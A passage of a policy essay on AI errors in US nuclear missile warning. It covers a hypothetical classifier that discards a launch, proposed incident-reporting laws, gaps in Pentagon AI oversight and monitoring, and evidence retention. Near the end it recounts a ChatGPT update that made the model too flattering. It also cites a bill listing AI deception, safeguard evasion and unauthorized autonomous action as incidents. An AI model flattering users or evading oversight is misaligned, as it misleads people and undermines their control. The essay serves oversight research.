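| Correct | Officials cancelled the operation; any wider change is not public | Dozens of changes to Maven and stricter target reviews, but the old databases remain |
| Remember | Not public | The new software checks may preserve part of the lesson |

The public learned of the ship incident only because people talked to CNN, roughly three to six months after it happened. That is a failure of disclosure, but it doesn't show that Special Operations Command learned nothing. Global Strike Command changed its training after the 2014 missile accident in Colorado while keeping the details secret, and Central Command seems to have done something similar after Minab. In May, the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, was among the military leaders who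 urged caution about AI, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). He may have had the ship incident in mind, but the timing alone can't establish that.

Special Operations Command could reasonably discipline the analyst for breaking a clear rule, but that alone would not stop another analyst from making the same mistake.

Lessons learned in secret also tend to stay within the organization that learned them. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post. If Special Operations Command now checks its chatbots more carefully, analysts elsewhere who support nuclear commanders may never hear why. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island had not been told about the earlier valve failure at Davis-Besse.

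### From hours to minutes

Neither incident involved a nuclear warning system. Officials dealing with the ship could compare the report with the original intelligence, and could have let the ship sail for another day while they did. The information about the school had been available for years. Duty officers facing a missile alert may have less than ten minutes, so a check that depends on someone deciding to reread the source material might come too late. But they can consult separate satellites and radars, and the officials who received the ship report may have had nothing comparable.

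The ship incident is most relevant to the intelligence used to interpret a warning. In the earlier example of a missile detector, a crisis raised the chance that a single sensor's alert was real from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. A false report that an enemy was preparing nuclear weapons could make officers wrongly believe they were in a crisis. They would then treat the same alert as 500 times more likely to be real, even if every sensor and computer in the warning chain was working normally.

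Minab illustrates the risk of assuming that a check exists. Officers might likewise expect a fusion model to alert them when one of its radars is failing, while the contractor thinks that is the job of whoever maintains the radar. A commander could find such a gap before an accident by asking both to write down what they think the system checks and comparing their answers.

Both incidents were also hard to overlook, because aircraft were in the air in one case and children had died in the other. If a classifier in a warning centre wrongly discarded a harmless but unusual signal, there would be no aircraft to recall and no victims for a journalist to ask about. These two cases therefore can't show how often the military overlooks minor AI errors, or whether it learns from the ones it finds.

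## Would today's rules and institutions catch an AI anomaly in nuclear warning?

Suppose a machine-learning classifier screens signals from American infrared satellites before a duty officer sees them. One night a foreign navy tests a new type of missile over its own waters. The classifier labels the launch a gas flare and discards it, so the officer doesn't see it. Three days later an analyst in another agency finds the launch in different data and phones the warning centre.

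In this invented case, the missile was never going to reach North America, and somebody happened to notice the error. The classifier might miss the same type of missile in an attack, so this is about the least harmful way a warning centre could discover the problem. Whether anyone would learn from it depends on who has to log the call, whether the miss counts as an incident, who may investigate, whether the supplier may see the data, and who can order a correction.

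### Logging the telephone call

Warning crews' logging instructions are mostly not public, and several of the main Pentagon directives on nuclear command and control are classified. A rule about discarded signals may exist, but outsiders can't check.

The public rules would probably not require a record of the anomaly. The Air Force's weapons safety manual covers American weapons. Its criterion on uncertified software might apply if the supplier had updated the classifier without approval, though it is unclear whether a warning system counts as a weapon system under the manual.

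The separate channel for operational reports comes closer to covering this failure, because it applies to threatening detections by a missile warning system. But the duty to report depends on the output of the software that failed, and the classifier reported no detection. If it had instead labelled a gas flare as a missile, an alert would have appeared and officers might have held a conference, which would have left a record.

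### Does a discarded launch count as an incident?

The Pentagon does not seem to have a department-wide system for reporting AI incidents. A House subcommittee proposed one for the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, the annual law that sets military policy. Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD*, calls it the first of its kind. It would be used to report, track, analyse and correct AI incidents.

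The Senate Armed Services Committee had a similar idea. Its draft of the bill, finished in June 2026, would set up a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The discarded launch would easily count as unintended behaviour, but the rules may not apply to a warning classifier, because the surrounding provisions mostly concern autonomous weapons and the use of force.

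A House amendment is broader. It covers AI meant to "materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Missile warning surely influences such decisions. But the amendment's examples are planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks, so a commander who preferred not to report an anomaly could argue that the amendment doesn't cover warning.

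Other proposals would put duties on suppliers. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) by Kirsten Gillibrand lists kinds of AI behaviour that would count as incidents, including evading safeguards, deception and unauthorized autonomous action. A classification error, such as labelling a missile as a gas flare, fits none of these. It would count only under a final, general category of behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to the Pentagon's operations, and only if someone recognized the risk.

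In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed another bill, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). It would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that it was material. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

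Those deadlines would help the Pentagon learn what a company knows about its own model. They would help less in the invented case, where the warning centre discovers the error and the company doesn't know about it. A small firm that supplied only a signal classifier might also fall below the $100 million threshold.

None of these proposals had become law by 8 December 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the defense bill. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, wrote that the House and Senate still appeared to be taking different approaches, with the Senate wanting to combine the bill with many other measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does include a "test and evaluation repository", whose title suggests a store of test data rather than a record of failures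 in service. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law, but the Senate committee's incident repository will bind the Pentagon only if that version includes it.

### Who may investigate, and who may see the data?

The unit that runs the classifier would probably investigate the error first. No public document appears to give any outside body the specific job of investigating AI errors in nuclear warning, though several such bodies could do it.

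The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate. The DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* AI governance and purchasing shows that inspectors already examine how the department manages AI. However, the law lets the defense secretary stop an inspector general's investigation that would require access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as the secretary tells Congress. An inquiry into missile warning could easily require both. GAO could also investigate, as it did after the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. But neither would know about the discarded launch unless someone told them. The experts who reviewed the missile force in 2014 had the same difficulty.

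Investigators would need the supplier's help to find out why the classifier failed. NORAD set a good precedent in 1980 when it let the contractor Ford Aerospace analyse the faulty chip. Defense contractors have many employees with security clearances, but a commercial AI company may have few. The company may also keep its model's weights secret from the government, while the government keeps satellite data secret from the company. In that case, neither could reproduce the error alone.

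In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on classified networks, according to Vincent. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the companies would receive the data from a failure. Contracts could specify this in advance, but the Pentagon has not been collecting lessons from the contracts it has already written. In a review of federal AI purchases, GAO found that officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require it. The missed lessons could include contract terms on data rights and testing.

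### Who can order a correction?

NORAD's commander could order a temporary workaround, such as having officers review every signal that the classifier labels a gas flare. A lasting correction might need new training data, a new contract or a different classifier, and several offices share responsibility for those. The head of US Strategic Command has led the NC3 enterprise since 2018 and helps set its requirements. The Space Force buys and runs many of the sensors and their software. The defense secretary can overrule all of them, but would first have to be told about the problem.

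The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees AI policy across the Pentagon, but it probably could not order a correction. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the CDAO gives guidance on responsible AI and the individual services and agencies carry it out. The office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, also lost some standing in August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

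Public documents also don't specify who may switch off one AI component while the rest of the warning system keeps running. That decision could be urgent. If the classifier has a blind spot for one country's new missile, leaving it on risks another miss, but switching it off might overwhelm the officers with detections of gas flares.

### The rules on human control

American leaders have made several commitments to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. These commitments apply mostly to the decision to use a weapon, which comes long after the classifier has sorted its signals.

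| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive on nuclear weapon system safety | In force | Preventing accidental or unauthorized arming, launch or detonation of American weapons |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2023) | In force | Human judgement over weapons that can select and attack targets |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 | Law | A policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision |
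| National Security Memorandum 25 and its framework (2024) | Revoked | A person in every step critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision |
| Senate committee's draft (June 2026) | Not law | A ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

Of these, only the revoked memorandum's framework clearly applied to the information a president would act on. But it required only that a person take part. In the hypothetical case a person did take part, but the launch was missing from that person's screen.

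The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly questions what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they must. A ban on automated launch is still worth having, because it rules out one of the worst possible uses of AI. The Senate draft would not have restricted the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand had wanted to ban in a separate bill.

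### Three of ten posts

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 is the best public evidence on how well the Pentagon oversees its AI. According to the report, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, which Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials doubted that the division would fill the other seven while the department was restructuring it.

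EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that, according to GAO, the council where officials discuss responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO also found that 29 of the 64 lines of work the Pentagon set out in 2022 to put its principles into practice were unfinished in April 2026.

GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Continuous monitoring is one of the few ways to catch an error like the discarded launch without relying on a chance telephone call. Four of the 10 had not identified any operational risks. GAO warned that 10 selected cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI and probably had more. None of the published findings is specific to nuclear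 warning, where standards may be higher.

The Pentagon has also cut its operational testing office, which checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut about half its staff, arguing that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department. The next budget request proposed cutting its funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft would give the same office the job of making sure that autonomous systems work as expected against an adaptive enemy. Other test organizations remain, but most belong to the military services that want the systems.

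### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and, according to GAO, sets new timelines for developing AI. The strategy argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. It asks the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

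Many of the Pentagon's critics agree that it needs to move quickly. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set requirements for reviewing military AI but also a policy of "maximizing" its use. In their summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), Coons and Reed argue that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace and that the United States could lose a decisive advantage, but add that "speed must be matched with care".

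The history of missile warning supports part of this case. NORAD spent years using computers that could not meet its needs, and their replacements arrived late. If every update to a classifier took two years to approve, officers would keep using a version with a known blind spot. A faster and more accurate system could also improve safety by giving leaders an extra minute or two to think, when the whole process may last less than ten minutes.

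Speed conflicts much more with testing before deployment than with learning afterwards. A computer can save its inputs automatically without delaying an alert, and investigators can work while the system runs. If the Pentagon accepts less testing for speed, more errors will reach the warning centres, and a good way to find and report them will matter more.

### Counting rejected outputs as near-misses

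One remedy would be to define near-misses to include AI outputs that caused no alarm. The definition could cover any alert that an officer rejected as wrong, and any signal that the AI discarded but that other evidence later traced to a missile. The crew in the invented case would then have to report the analyst's call.

Reports could overwhelm the people who read them. Reviewers could manage the rejected alerts, since the detector in the earlier example produced only about ten false alerts from 10,000 events a year. Discarded signals would be harder to review because there would be almost 10,000 of them. If five of those were really missiles and reviewers checked 200 at random, they would have only about a one in ten chance of finding even one.

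Reviewers would do better to start from known launches. Countries and companies attempt more than 250 orbital launches a year, most of them announced in advance. Staff could check whether the classifier recognized each one that the satellites saw. If it missed none of 250, they could be 95 percent confident that its miss rate for such launches was below about 1.2 percent. These checks would reveal a serious loss of sensitivity within months, though they wouldn't prove that the classifier could recognize a new military missile.

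### Keeping the evidence

Investigators would need the original data and software to rerun the discarded launch. In the invented case, three days passed before anyone noticed, but it could as easily have been a year. The centre would therefore need to keep discarded data for much longer than it takes to investigate an alarm.

Controlling the record is harder, because a supplier that can delete old versions of the model, or a unit that can overwrite its own logs, could destroy evidence without meaning to. Airliners carry flight recorders that the crew can't edit. A warning centre could send copies of its records to a separate archive, but its contracts would have to give the government the right to keep each version of the model. The archive would be a valuable target for spies, because it would list the signals that the American system fails to recognize.

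### Cleared investigators and protection for reporters

A small standing team with security clearances could investigate without asking the command for permission. It would need an independent budget, access to the archive, and automatic notice of each near-miss. Recruiting the team would be difficult because it would need expertise in both advanced AI and nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

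Congress is considering a civilian version of this idea. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a November bill that followed a series of technology outages. An earlier board of this kind, the Cyber Safety Review Board, sharply criticized Microsoft's security in a 2024 report. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. A board for nuclear warning would therefore need legal protection from the officials it might embarrass.

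The people who report errors need protection too. An existing law forbids reprisals against service members who tell Congress or an inspector general about wrongdoing or a serious danger to public safety. It would help an officer whose commander tried to suppress a report of the discarded launch. It would do much less for an officer who was told about the launch, forgot to log it and wanted to admit this a week later. To protect that officer, the command would need a policy like the one in civil aviation, which waives the penalty for an honest mistake if the person reports it promptly.

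Automatic records would reduce the need for crew members to admit mistakes, but crews may know things that no computer has recorded, such as an informal habit of ignoring alerts from one oil field.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent examination of whether a country's nuclear forces are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out such reviews periodically and to include AI in them. In the United States, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022. The later review's detailed findings are not public, so outsiders can't tell how closely it looked at AI.

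These reviews can find faults that no single incident would expose. For example, reviewers could ask who is responsible for checking the discarded signals. But a review every five years suits equipment that changes slowly. If engineers retrain a classifier every month, the reviewers will see one version out of 60. They would learn more by examining how engineers approve and record each change, and by requiring an extra review for large changes.

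Reviewers can usually only recommend changes. The 1990 panel on weapon safety had the most effect where the defense secretary was ready to act, and a fail-safe review would probably depend on the same kind of support.

### What AI developers publish

Some AI companies already publish accounts of their errors. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and within days it explained what had gone wrong. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its measurements looked good.

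That September Anthropic described three faults in its computer systems that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. The faults overlapped and affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's routine tests had not caught them. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to find. Secrecy at a warning centre could similarly slow down a supplier's engineers.

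Both companies learned about these problems partly because many customers complained. A warning centre has only a few officers on each shift, and they would have no reason to complain about a signal they had never seen. The disclosures were also voluntary, so they can't show how many other errors the companies found but did not disclose. But they show that an organization can explain an AI failure in useful detail within weeks, without publishing the model.

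### Other nuclear states

Much less is known about how other countries would handle the same error. In 2022 the United Kingdom and France joined the United States in promising to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has been building new warning satellites and radars, but its commitment is narrower than the 2022 promise because it does not mention the information behind the decision.

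Russia has made no equally clear joint commitment. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, designed to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership, but there is no good public evidence on whether the system uses machine learning. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published little about AI in their nuclear forces. None of the nine nuclear-armed states appears to have published a rule for reporting AI errors in missile warning. Canada has no nuclear weapons but helps to run NORAD. It is not public whether an American supplier that found a fault would have to tell Canadian officials.

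States could still share some lessons. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Like the American reporting rules, this agreement would not cover a signal that software had discarded. Over New Year 2000, Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to watch for false warnings in case computers misread the date. Later that year the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but they never did.

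No government would tell a rival which missiles its classifier fails to recognize, because the rival could design new ones to exploit the gap. Governments could more safely exchange lists of harmless events that cause false alerts and notices of upcoming launches. Engineers could use both to test their classifiers. The notices would also have to reach the people on duty. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, and the launch caused one of the four false warnings that Forden studied.
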